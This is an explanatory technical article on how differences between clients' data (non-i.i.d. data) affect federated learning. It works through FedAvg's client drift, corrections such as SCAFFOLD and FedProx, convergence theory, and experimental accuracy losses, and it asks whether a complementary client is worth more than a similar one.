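# Non-i.i.d. Client Data in Federated Learning, and Why a Complementary Client Can Be Worth More Than a Similar One

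## How federated learning works and how client data can differ

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Each data holder, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the updated copy to a central server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, where the clients were mobile phones and the data were typed text and photographs. Within a few years Google was using the method in its phone keyboard and Apple in the voice classifier for "Hey Siri". *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) also lists proposed uses in drug discovery, reinsurance and medical imaging.

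Federated learning is useful in medicine because patients are spread across many hospitals. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States had over two million new cancer cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, had only about a tenth of them. For a rare disease, no single hospital may see enough patients to train an accurate model. Hospitals can get around this by training a model together, but their patients, equipment and habits are very different. Researchers call such client data non-i.i.d., meaning they are not independent samples from one common distribution. These differences make joint training harder, but they are also part of the reason to attempt it.

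### One round of training

Training happens in rounds. In the phone version that Avent and colleagues describe, the server picks some of the clients that qualify, such as phones that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current model and train it on their own data. The server then gathers the results, perhaps without waiting for the slowest phones, and updates the shared model. A typical phone application needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, which take one to ten days.

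The standard algorithm for this is FedAvg, short for Federated Averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed along with the name of the field. It looks for the model parameters w that minimise

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w).

Here Fₖ(w) is the model's average error (the "loss") on the nₖ records of client k, and n is the total number of records across all clients. Each client's loss is weighted by its number of records, so f(w) equals the average loss over the pooled records of all clients.

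Each client starts from the shared model and takes many small steps of gradient descent. A step takes a small batch b of the client's records and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss ℓ on that batch: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where η sets the size of the step. After a fixed number of passes through its records, client k returns its model wₖ. The server then computes the new shared model as

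w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ,

with n now counting only the records of the clients that took part. Suppose a hospital with 9,000 records and a clinic with 1,000 train together, and some parameter ends up at 2.0 in the hospital's copy and 5.0 in the clinic's. The new value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 2.3. The weights depend on the number of records and on nothing else, so if the clinic's 1,000 patients all had a disease that the hospital never sees, its weight would still be 0.1.

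If every client took just one step, using all its records, averaging their models would give the same result as a single step on the pooled data, because the weighted mean of the clients' gradients is the gradient of f. FedAvg has clients take more local steps to reduce communication, which is slow and expensive on phones. From the second local step onwards, the clients compute their gradients at different points, so the weighted mean of those gradients no longer equals the gradient of f. When their data also differ, each client's copy moves towards the best model for that client, an effect called client drift.

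McMahan and colleagues tested averaging by training two digit-recognition models on 600 images each. When the models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, their average did better on the full training set than either model, which is why every round of FedAvg begins with a common model. Both sets of images came from the same distribution, though, so this test is no evidence about clients whose data differ.

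We can also use the formula to define precisely what it means for client data to differ. If all the records were assigned to clients at random, each client's loss Fₖ(w) would on average equal the overall loss f(w), and any client's data could represent the full dataset. In the non-i.i.d. case, Fₖ may be an arbitrarily poor approximation of f.

### Phones and hospitals, one model or many

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings that use this procedure. Cross-device learning runs on phones and similar devices. There can be up to ten billion of them, of which 50 to 5,000 train in any one round. Each device will probably take part only once, and the server cannot address it individually. Cross-silo learning involves organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically 2 to 100 of them. The server can address each organisation individually, and each is almost always reachable and can take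 part in every round.

Choosing a particular partner matters mainly in the cross-silo setting, since negotiating individually with a billion phones is impractical. Cross-silo clients have to sign contracts and pay for engineering, and they may be business rivals. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who had worked on such projects. The most common points of failure were negotiations over infrastructure cost, privacy and incentives. Differences between clients' data came up much less in these interviews than in the research literature. One remedy for unequal contributions was to require similar quantities of training data from every client, which is easy to check but does not account for what the data contain.

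The value of a partner also depends on whether the clients want one global model or a personalised model for each client. FedAvg produces a global model, which engineers can test before release and which can serve clients who have no data. A personalised model learns from the other clients but fits its own client's distribution. In an extreme case from Avent and colleagues, each client holds examples of only one class. A good global model is then hard to train, but a local model can be perfect for its client by always predicting that client's class. A client that will only ever meet its own class therefore gains nothing from partners, though training a global model still requires all of them.

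Sometimes the intended users are not among the clients. Xie, Su and Mi (2026), in *Beyond Non-IID*, observe that the usual objective treats all clients symmetrically, as though their combined data represented the people the model will serve. For example, phone owners who opt in to training may come from a narrow demographic group, but the product has to work for everyone else too. They therefore measure a client's usefulness against a stated target distribution, so the same client can be valuable for one target and useless or even harmful for another.

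### Four ways for client data to differ

Write x for an input, such as a chest X-ray, and y for its label, such as the diagnosis. Each client has its own joint distribution p(x,y), which gives the frequency of every combination of the two. It splits into two factors:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x).

For a hospital, p(x) describes which patients it treats and what their scans look like, and p(y|x) describes which diagnosis goes with a given scan.

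Under covariate shift, clients differ in p(x) but have the same p(y|x). *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, gives the example of one hospital with mostly young patients and another with mostly old ones, where the same medical knowledge links findings to diagnoses in both. Equipment can have a similar effect. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a review of the method in eye care, lists imaging devices that vary by manufacturer and generation. One model can in principle serve all such clients, because they share a single relation p(y|x) and each client's data covers a different part of it.

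Concept shift means that p(y|x) differs between clients. If one hospital diagnoses hypertension from 130/80 and another from 140/90, a patient with a reading of 135/85 has hypertension at the first but not at the second. A model that sees only the reading cannot agree with both hospitals, however much data it is trained on. Avent and colleagues conclude that some form of personalisation may be essential in such cases. The survey of collaborative learning also uses diagnostic standards for hypertension as its example, but considers concept shift rather rare. Its frequency may depend on the field, since the eye-care review treats referral thresholds that follow local practice as an ordinary difficulty of working across sites.

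Label skew is easier to see from the other factorisation, p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y). The proportions of the classes, p(y), differ between clients, as they do between a referral centre for rare tumours and a general hospital, while each class looks the same everywhere. In that case p(y|x) also stays the same only when the input determines the label. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of the X-rays of patients with tuberculosis and on 10% of all others. At a hospital where half the patients have tuberculosis, 89% of those with the shadow have the disease. At one where 5% have it, the figure is 30%. Photographs of cats and lorries are rarely ambiguous in this way, so experiments on such images can treat a missing class as a gap in a client's data rather than a difference in p(y|x).

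Clients can also differ in how much data they have. A small clinic may have thousands of records and a large institution millions. The difference also depends on what is counted. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* (Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues, 2026) used five intensive-care databases, the largest of which covers about 200,000 stays at 208 American hospitals. A Swiss database covers only 33,000 stays, but its monitors record every two to five minutes. After the researchers cut the stays into training episodes and dropped those with too many gaps, the Swiss site supplied 57% of the episodes and the American hospitals 8%. Weighting clients by their number of examples would therefore have given the Swiss site most of the weight.

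Real collaborations probably mix all of these. Avent and colleagues called the differences between real clients an important open question in 2019, and researchers have mostly worked around it by creating artificial differences in their experiments.

### How laboratories make clients differ

Few datasets come from a real federation, so researchers usually divide a public dataset among simulated clients. McMahan and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 100 clients. They sorted the images by digit, cut the list into 200 pieces of 300 and gave each client two pieces, so most clients had images of only two digits. They called this split pathological and meant it as a stress test.

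The most common way to split a dataset among clients today uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) draws each client's mix of classes q from Dir(αp), where p is the overall mix and α controls the skew. As α grows, every client's mix approaches p, and as α shrinks towards zero, each client ends up with a single class. The paper applies this method to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients of 500 images each. Other studies, among them *FedAgain* (2026), which concerns kidney-stone images, instead draw proportions for each class and use them to divide that class among the clients, so clients differ in size as well as in mix.

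The same α can mean different degrees of skew in different papers. Hsu and colleagues divide α across the ten classes, so α = 0.1 gives each class a parameter of 0.01 and leaves nearly every client with one class. A class-by-class split usually applies the full 0.1 to every client, which produces milder skew. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the range for strong skew, but this is a rule of thumb.

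Researchers simulate the other differences too. *FedTopo* (2025) varies how much data each client has by drawing the amounts from a Dirichlet distribution. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) simulates covariate shift by rotating some clients' images, or by giving clients different sub-classes of the same broad categories. For concept shift, some clients label digits as odd or even, while others label the same digits as below or above five.

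Label skew is still the most common way to simulate differences between clients, but it can leave their images looking much alike. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (Siomos, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) split a photograph dataset among ten clients with a Dirichlet recipe at α = 0.1. The class mixes were very unequal, with an average divergence between clients of 0.57 on a measure that is zero for identical mixes. The pictures hardly differed in appearance, and a split that grouped them by visual content produced a distance between clients about 18 times as large. In two datasets with natural clients, skin images from six sources and handwriting from 3,550 people, the class mixes diverged by only 0.12 and 0.13. Comparing different datasets is rough, but the usual setting seems to make class proportions much more unequal than they are at real sites. It also misses other differences between hospitals.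 *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI* uses a Dirichlet split of one public dataset and acknowledges that this does not reproduce differences in scanner make, field strength or labelling practice.

### Similar and complementary clients

A similar client has data that largely repeat those of another client or the rest of the group. A complementary client has inputs or classes that the others lack, under the same relation p(y|x). This distinction follows Yan, Cui and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Balancing Similarity and Complementarity for Federated Learning* that clients should look for partners with a different p(x) and a matching p(y|x). They start from the premise that two identical clients can learn nothing from each other. In practice, similar clients are not identical. A second hospital with the same kind of patients still adds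 new patients, and that alone can improve a model when records are scarce.

A client can differ from the others without being complementary. The hospital with its own threshold for hypertension, for example, has labels that contradict the others'. Complementarity also depends on which clients are already in the group. If two clinics specialise in tuberculosis, either one may be complementary to a group of general hospitals, but once one has joined, the other is largely a similar client.

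Suppose three general hospitals with 10,000 chest X-rays each have trained a model together and have room for one more client. A fourth general hospital offers another 10,000 X-rays of the same kind. A tuberculosis clinic offers 500 X-rays of a disease the hospitals have barely seen. Which should join, and what should it receive?

How to reward clients is also an open question. Avent and colleagues mention money or final models of differing quality, partly because clients may resent free-riding, where rivals contribute little and get the same model. FedAvg would give the clinic's model a weight of 500 in 30,500, or 1.6%. Paying clients by contribution would require a way to score it, and much of the literature uses the Shapley value from game theory. The clinic might not even get a model that works on its own patients. Ellrott and colleagues advise federations to check for sites that supply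 rare cases but get poor local performance in return.

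## Theory of the harm: why averaging models trained on different data goes wrong

Whichever client the three hospitals admit, FedAvg will have to merge models trained on different records. The merged model can be much worse than one trained on the pooled records. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) reports test accuracy up to 54.5 points lower when each client held a single class. The cause is client drift, which can arise even in a problem with two clients and one parameter.

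### Client drift with two clients and one parameter

Client 1 has the loss F₁(w) = ½w² and client 2 has F₂(w) = ½·4(w − 1)². Trained alone, client 1 would reach w = 0 and client 2 would reach w = 1. The factor of 4 is the curvature of client 2's loss, so moving w away from client 2's best value raises its loss four times as much as the same move raises client 1's. If both have the same number of records, FedAvg should minimise the plain average of the two losses. The gradients, w and 4(w − 1), cancel at the optimum, w = 0.8.

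Suppose the server already has this answer and sends out w = 0.8, and the clients train with a step size of 0.1. Each local step multiplies client 1's distance from 0 by 0.9 and client 2's distance from 1 by 0.6. After one step the clients are at 0.72 and 0.88, and their average is still 0.8. After ten steps they are at 0.279 and 0.999, and the average is 0.639. Client 2 has nearly reached its own optimum, while client 1, whose slope is gentler, is still moving toward 0. Further rounds of ten local steps bring the average down to about 0.604, where it stays.

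A formula gives the resting point for any clients with quadratic losses. If client i has curvature hᵢ and its own optimum at wᵢ, and all clients have equal weight, FedAvg with K local steps of size η settles at

w = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ, where aᵢ = 1 − (1 − ηhᵢ)ᴷ.

The true optimum has the same form with hᵢ in place of aᵢ. The weight aᵢ is the fraction of the distance to its own optimum that client i covers in one round. With K = 1 it equals ηhᵢ, so the weights are proportional to the curvatures and FedAvg reaches the true optimum, 0.8. With K = 10 the weights are 0.651 and 0.994, which gives 0.604. As K grows, every weight approaches 1 whatever the client's curvature, so FedAvg approaches the plain average of the clients' optima, here 0.5.

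Pathak and Wainwright (2020) derived this fixed point in *FedSplit* for least-squares problems with any number of parameters. They assumed exact gradients and full participation, so neither noise nor missing clients can explain the error. The formula also shows that drift causes no lasting error when all clients share an optimum, because the weights then do not matter. The same is true when they share a curvature, because the weights are then equal in both formulas, however far apart the optima are.

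A smaller step size also reduces the error, but it slows convergence. With η = 0.01, ten local steps end at 0.778, but each round closes only about 22% of the remaining gap, compared with 82% at η = 0.1. Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, argue that drift should be understood as this trade-off between speed and accuracy. For quadratic losses, they prove that FedAvg is ordinary gradient descent on a "surrogate" loss that is easier to minimise but has its minimum in a slightly wrong place. In the two-client problem, starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, ten local steps per round reach 0.585 after two rounds, while one local step per round reaches only 0.35. The one-step method overtakes in the fifth round and goes on to 0.8. (With a single parameter, a larger step would speed up the one-step method just as well. With many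 parameters, the steepest direction limits the step size, and local steps make progress along the flat ones.) A federation that can run only a few rounds may therefore do better with more local steps, despite the bias.

### How proofs measure the difference between clients

Neural networks have no such formula, so convergence proofs put a bound on how much clients differ and work out how much damage that permits. The usual measure is gradient dissimilarity, the smallest ζ for which

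Σₖ pₖ‖∇Fₖ(w) − ∇f(w)‖² ≤ ζ² at every w,

where pₖ = nₖ/n is client k's weight. In the two-client problem the gradients at the optimum are 0.8 and −0.8, so the dissimilarity at that point is 0.8. But the condition has to hold everywhere, and the gap between w and 4(w − 1) grows without limit as w moves away. No finite ζ satisfies it, even for this very simple pair of clients.

*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) uses a looser version, which bounds the average squared client gradient by G² + B²‖∇f(w)‖². The two clients satisfy it with G = 1 and B² = 2. The paper also defines Hessian dissimilarity, δ, which limits how far any client's curvature may be from the average. For curvatures of 1 and 4 the average is 2.5, so δ is 1.5. The two measures are separate, since clients with identical curvatures have δ = 0 even if their optima, and hence their gradients, are far apart.

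### What the first analyses proved

Before 2019, proofs about FedAvg assumed that clients had identically distributed data, that every client took part in every round, or both. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) dropped both assumptions in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*. They proved that FedAvg reaches the optimum when the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount μ. The error falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of local steps each client has taken. They measure how much the clients' data differ with Γ, the lowest value of the average loss minus the average of the clients' own lowest losses. Γ is 0.2 in the two-client problem, and a larger Γ raises the error bound.

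The bound also contains a term that grows with the square of the number of local steps per round. As that number rises, the rounds needed for a given accuracy first fall, because clients do more work between messages, and then rise, because drift outweighs the benefit of the extra work. Li, Yang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a simple classifier on unbalanced datasets, but not on a balanced set of handwritten digits, and they did not explain the exception.

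Convergence to the optimum depends on a step size that shrinks over time. For a fixed η and more than one local step, the same paper constructs a regression problem in which FedAvg stops at a distance from the optimum at least proportional to (K − 1)η. The two-client problem behaves similarly, with the error falling from 0.196 to 0.022 when η drops from 0.1 to 0.01. Shrinking the step size removes the bias but loses some of the speed that local steps were meant to provide.

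Karimireddy and colleagues then showed that FedAvg can be slower than gradient descent with one step per round, the method it was meant to improve on. They constructed strongly convex problems on which FedAvg's error after R rounds is at least of order G²/(μR²), even with exact gradients and every client present. On those problems, the error of gradient descent shrinks by a constant factor each round, so it eventually falls below FedAvg's. This is a worst case, but it rules out any general guarantee that local steps save communication when clients differ.

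### SCAFFOLD: subtracting each client's own pull

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed SCAFFOLD as a remedy. Each client i stores a control variate cᵢ, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server stores the average c of these estimates.

1. The server sends out the model and c.
2. Client i takes K steps of the form w ← w − η(∇Fᵢ(w) − cᵢ + c). Each step removes the estimated pull of the client's own data and adds the estimated pull of everyone's.
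3. The client replaces cᵢ with the average of the uncorrected gradients it has just computed.
4. It sends back the change in its model and the change in cᵢ, and the server averages both.

In the two-client problem, suppose SCAFFOLD starts at 0.604, where FedAvg with ten local steps gets stuck, and all control variates start at zero. The first round is identical to FedAvg, so the average stays at 0.604, but the clients now hold control variates of 0.39 and −0.39. Over the next three rounds the average moves to 0.683, 0.741 and 0.773, and it continues towards 0.8. Once the control variates are accurate, client 1 follows the gradient w − 0.8 and client 2 follows 4(w − 1) + 0.8, which equals 4(w − 0.8). Both clients then have their optimum at 0.8, so averaging no longer pulls the model away from it. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) also describes the ideal correction as the negative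 of each client's gradient at the common optimum.

However much the clients differ, SCAFFOLD provably needs no more rounds than gradient descent that uses the same number of records per round. For quadratic losses, it also benefits from local steps if the clients' curvatures are similar. The best number of local steps is about the largest curvature divided by δ. For the two clients here, that is 4/1.5, or between two and three.

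Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods by counting the rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% test accuracy on handwritten characters. They split the data among 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. In the "sorted" split, clients received data in order of label, and in the other split they received 10% of their data at random and the rest in order of label.

| Local passes per round | FedAvg, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | FedAvg, 10% random | SCAFFOLD, 10% random |
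|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

One gradient step per round took 317 rounds on the sorted data and 365 on the other split. On sorted data, extra local work therefore made FedAvg worse than using no local steps, but a small random share of data reversed the effect. SCAFFOLD was faster than FedAvg in all these settings, though on sorted data it too did best with a single local pass.

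SCAFFOLD sends twice as much data per round as FedAvg, and each client has to keep its control variate between rounds. A phone that takes part only once would never use its stored control variate, so the method suits hospitals and companies better. SCAFFOLD also leaves some error when gradients are noisy, because it corrects for differences between clients but not for the errors that noise adds during local training. *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (2026) shows that, with a constant step size, part of SCAFFOLD's bias does not shrink as more clients join, even if all of them have the same objective.

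### FedProx and other corrections

FedProx, from Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, keeps clients from wandering too far. Instead of minimising Fₖ(w), client k approximately minimises

Fₖ(w) + (λ/2)‖w − wᵗ‖²,

where wᵗ is the model the server sent at the start of the round. The added "proximal" term costs nothing at wᵗ and grows with the distance from it. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg drops, and this helped convergence in their experiments.

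The proximal term reduces the drift without correcting its direction. If the two clients minimise the new objective exactly, FedProx settles at 0.615 for λ = 1 and at 0.759 for λ = 10. It would approach 0.8 only as λ grew without limit, when the clients would hardly move. Pathak and Wainwright give the general formula, and Li, Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not improve on the convergence rate of ordinary distributed gradient descent. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) similarly finds that, with the best choice of its parameter, FedProx has the same convergence rate as FedAvg. In the handwriting experiment, FedProx failed to reach the target within 1,000 rounds on sorted data, although Karimireddy and colleagues had fixed λ at 1 and note that tuning might have helped.

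Other corrections address particular sources of error. Clients that make the same number of passes through their data take different numbers of steps if their datasets differ in size. If client 1 takes ten steps and client 2 takes one, with equal weights, FedAvg settles at 0.38, which is worse than averaging the two optima. FedNova, the method from the paper on objective inconsistency, divides each client's update by the number of steps the client took, which gives 0.86 in this example. FedDyn changes the penalty from round to round so that the clients' optima match the common one, and FedDC tracks each client's accumulated drift in an extra variable.

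A method with the correct fixed point may still fail to converge to it. Pathak and Wainwright designed FedSplit so that its only fixed point would be the true optimum. *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning* (2021) tested it on two clients with simple quadratic losses, using a new implementation because the original code was not public. FedSplit diverged for every odd number of local steps from 1 to 41.

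### The objection that the bounds are too pessimistic

FedAvg often works well on real federated data, although by these bounds it should struggle. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2022) traces the mismatch to gradient dissimilarity. Proofs that rely on this measure add up the sizes of the clients' individual deviations, so two deviations in opposite directions both count in full, even though they may cancel in the average that updates the shared model.

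Their alternative measure is the average drift at the optimum. Every client starts at the common optimum and takes its local steps, and the drift is the average of the resulting moves divided by the step size times the number of steps. In the two-client problem with ten steps, client 1 moves down by 0.521 and client 2 moves up by 0.199, so the average drift is 0.161. If the curvatures were equal, the moves would cancel exactly.

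Wang and colleagues also construct a case in which large differences between clients do no harm. In this example of covariate shift, each client has different inputs, but all labels follow the same linear rule plus random noise. Because of the noise, each client's small dataset has a slightly different optimum, and gradient dissimilarity can be arbitrarily large. Over many clients the noise averages out, so FedAvg converges to the true rule, and more local steps make it converge faster. The result matters for complementary clients, which also share p(y|x) with the rest of the group.

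They then measured drift on a handwriting dataset divided by writer and on next-word prediction with Stack Overflow text. The average drift at the optimum stayed close to zero as local steps increased. During training on the handwriting data, the quantity that earlier proofs used was about ten times the true average bias at rounds 50 and 100. They also prove that, for strongly convex losses, FedAvg converges as fast when clients have different data as when they have identical data, provided the average drift is zero.

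The objection has limits, some of which Wang and colleagues state. On artificially partitioned data, larger differences go with slower convergence, and where the average drift is large they suggest personalised models. The cancellation in their example also relies on many clients and a model that can represent the true rule. A cross-silo federation of five hospitals has far fewer deviations to average out.

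### Curvature in the theory of 2025 and 2026

Recent work compares FedAvg with mini-batch SGD, in which each client computes K gradients at the shared model and the server takes a single step with their average. Mini-batch SGD has no drift, but it updates the model only once per round. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) proved that for general convex losses, limiting how much client gradients differ at the optimum is not enough for FedAvg to beat mini-batch SGD. The doctoral thesis *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (Patel, 2025) concludes that second-order heterogeneity, meaning differences in curvature between clients' losses, is what matters. Local steps help if these differences are small. Where local steps don't help, classical methods such as mini-batch SGD are the best available in the worst case.

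Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, extended the result from strongly convex to general convex losses. Leaving out noise and constant factors, the error after R rounds is at most

- L·D²/R for mini-batch SGD, and
- L·D²/(KR) + (Lτ²)^(1/3)·D²/R^(2/3) + (Lζ*²D⁴)^(1/3)/R^(2/3) for FedAvg.

L is the largest curvature, D the distance from the starting point to the optimum, τ the difference in curvature between clients, and ζ* the gradient dissimilarity at the optimum. Taking K local steps divides only the first of FedAvg's terms by K and leaves the other two unchanged. Comparing the expressions shows that FedAvg can win only if τ is below roughly L/√R, and the paper's lower bound gives the same threshold. With R = 100 rounds, the clients' curvatures can differ by at most about a tenth of L. The longer training goes on, the more alike the clients need to be,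 which fits the trade-off that Charles and Konečný described.

The τ term also remains when ζ* is zero, so clients that agree on the best model can still slow each other down because their local paths diverge. This may be why a missing class hurts training even on images with unambiguous labels, although these theorems assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have.

Patel, Stich and colleagues write that existing theory "only partially explains" when local updates help under realistic differences between clients. *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?* (2025) analyses the distance between the result of one FedAvg update and the weighted average of the clients' own optima, which corresponds to 0.5 in the two-client problem. According to *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026), most analyses still rely on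 bounded gradient dissimilarity.

### A cost with no benefit to set against it

All of these bounds limit the gap between the trained model and the best model for a fixed set of clients, so they have no term for what a client adds to the set. If client 2 leaves the two-client problem, every measure of difference falls to zero and FedAvg converges to the exact optimum, w = 0. But client 2's loss there is 2, compared with 0.31 at the biased answer of 0.604.

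FedAvg is safe under the same conditions in which clients have the least to offer each other. Pathak and Wainwright remark that if all clients shared an optimum, there would be "little point in sharing data". Patel, Stich and colleagues observe that clients with identical distributions help each other mainly by reducing noise.

Research on client selection interprets the same quantities differently. Balivada, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Selection Methodology For Efficient Federated Learning*, call heterogeneity a "double-edged sword" because diverse data help a model generalise but make it harder to train. Masud, Jahin and Hasan (2025), in *HeteRo-Select*, give a client a higher score when its update points away from the consensus, on the grounds that its data are probably under-represented. A convergence proof counts the same disagreement only as error, and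 by that standard the fourth general hospital is a better partner than the tuberculosis clinic, whatever the clinic's 500 X-rays contain.

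## Experiments on the harm: how much accuracy skewed data cost

The convergence bounds do not give the accuracy a trained network will lose. Since 2018, researchers have measured the drop in accuracy by splitting public datasets among simulated clients. Their results range from no drop to a model that does no better than guessing. The kind and degree of skew explain much of this range, and training choices explain a good part of the rest.

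### Clients with one or two classes

The loss of 54.5 points quoted earlier comes from *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*. The researchers divided three datasets equally among ten clients: handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and recordings of ten spoken keywords. Each client received a random share of the data, data from two classes, or data from one. With the larger of two batch sizes, the test accuracies in per cent were:

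| Training | Digits | Photographs | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, no clients | 98.69 | 81.51 | 84.46 |
| FedAvg, random shares | 98.69 | 80.83 | 84.82 |
| FedAvg, two classes each | 96.29 | 67.00 | 72.30 |
| FedAvg, one class each | 92.17 | 43.85 | 40.82 |

When clients held random shares of the data, FedAvg matched pooled training. Skewed data lowered accuracy most, from 86.28% to 31.78% on the keywords, when batches were smaller, which means more local steps per round. It also damaged a model that already worked. When the researchers started from a network they had trained on pooled photographs, FedAvg with one-class clients reduced its accuracy to 61.72%.

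The measure of skew was the earth mover's distance, which adds up, over all classes, the gap between a class's share at the client and its share overall. With ten equally common classes, a one-class client scores 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, and a client with two equal classes scores 1.6. Accuracy on the photographs fell only slightly at first, from 81.0% at a distance of 0 to 78.2% at 1.08, then to 69.1% at 1.62, 54.4% at 1.764 and 44.0% at 1.8. At 1.764, 98.2% of a client's images show one class. The other 1.8%, about 90 of each client's 5,000 images, raised accuracy by about ten points compared with one-class clients.

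A little data from the classes a client lacks can therefore help a lot, and the paper's remedy relies on this. Each client held 4,000 photographs of a single class, and the server gave every client the same balanced set of another 4,000. Accuracy rose from 44% to 74.12%. Giving clients only half of that set worked almost as well if the server first trained a starting model on the full set. The paper describes this as sharing 5% of the total data, but the 2,000 shared images equal half of each client's own data. The remedy also requires someone who can release a balanced set, which is unlikely for a rare disease.

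### Between identical and one-class clients

Hsu and colleagues tested the range between these extremes with their Dirichlet splits of CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, of which 5 to 40 trained in each round. Accuracy changed most at low α, where nearly all of each client's data comes from one class. In the most skewed settings, FedAvg reached 30.1%, compared with 86.0% for pooled training.

They recovered most of that loss by changing only what the server does. With "server momentum", the server keeps a running total of each round's average update Δw, v ← βv + Δw, and subtracts v from the model. This raised accuracy from 30.1% to 76.9%, probably because five one-class clients cover at most five of the ten classes in a round, and the running total retains some of the updates from classes seen in earlier rounds. Learning rates across two orders of magnitude gave good results with similar clients,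 but the rate needed careful tuning when skew was strong and few clients took part in each round. Studies that fix one learning rate for every split may therefore overstate the harm from skew.

The same α can also produce easy and hard splits. *FedGPS* (2025) reports FedAvg's accuracy on five splits of CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, all drawn with α = 0.1, and the results run from 39.41% to 57.61%. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, measured the skew of the splits themselves. They used the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two clients have the same class mix and 1 when they have no class in common. With 30 clients, the accuracies in per cent were:

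| Dataset | Pooled | FedAvg, distance 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Best other method at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 70.50 | 66.12 | 63.41 | 58.85 | 43.22 | 44.33 |
| Clothing images | 90.90 | 90.68 | 89.92 | 88.15 | 80.37 | 81.10 |
| Heart measurements | 63.74 | 57.97 | 55.69 | 50.88 | 41.35 | 42.49 |
| Forest cover | 95.60 | 94.95 | 84.92 | 77.55 | 59.10 | 59.46 |

On the photographs, dividing the data among 30 clients lowers accuracy by 4.4 points even without skew. A distance of 0.5 lowers it by another 2.7 points, and a distance of 0.9 (α = 0.03) by 22.9. None of the four alternatives to FedAvg, which included FedProx and two rules for selecting clients, recovered more than 1.2 points at the highest skew. That is less than the spread between repeated runs on most of the datasets.

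### Skew in classes, inputs and quantities

Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, compared kinds of skew on nine datasets, usually with ten clients, and label skew did the most harm by far. Some of their label-skew experiments have since been repeated in the training framework Flower, under the same title. In that re-run, FedAvg reached 71.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with identical clients, 62.47% with a Dirichlet split at 0.5, 59.11% with three classes per client, 51.17% with two, and 10.00% with one, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Li, Diao and colleagues had originally reported 68.2% for the Dirichlet split, almost six points more than the re-run. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* reported 44% on the same one-class split, with clients that made one local pass per round instead of ten and trained for 500 rounds instead of 50.

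Differences in inputs hardly affected accuracy. When Li, Diao and colleagues divided handwritten digits by writer, FedAvg scored 99.4%, compared with 99.3% for a random split. They also built a small dataset that isolates complementary clients. Its points lie in a cube, and each point's label depends on which side of a central plane it falls. They cut the cube into eight blocks and gave each of four clients two opposite blocks, so no two clients covered the same region. FedAvg scored 99.8% with this split and 99.7% when the points were shuffled. The problem is very easy, but merging clients that covered different inputs under the same labeling rule did not reduce accuracy. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) likewise treats feature skew as a useful part of data diversity.

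Most tests of feature skew add random noise to some clients' data, which is a poor substitute for a different scanner. With strong noise on the heart measurements, Jimenez and colleagues saw FedAvg's accuracy fall from 57.97% to 29.43%, but pooled training on the noisy data reached only 28.97%, so the loss came from the noise rather than from averaging. On the forest data, however, pooled training reached 68.53% with the same noise, while FedAvg reached 50.01%.

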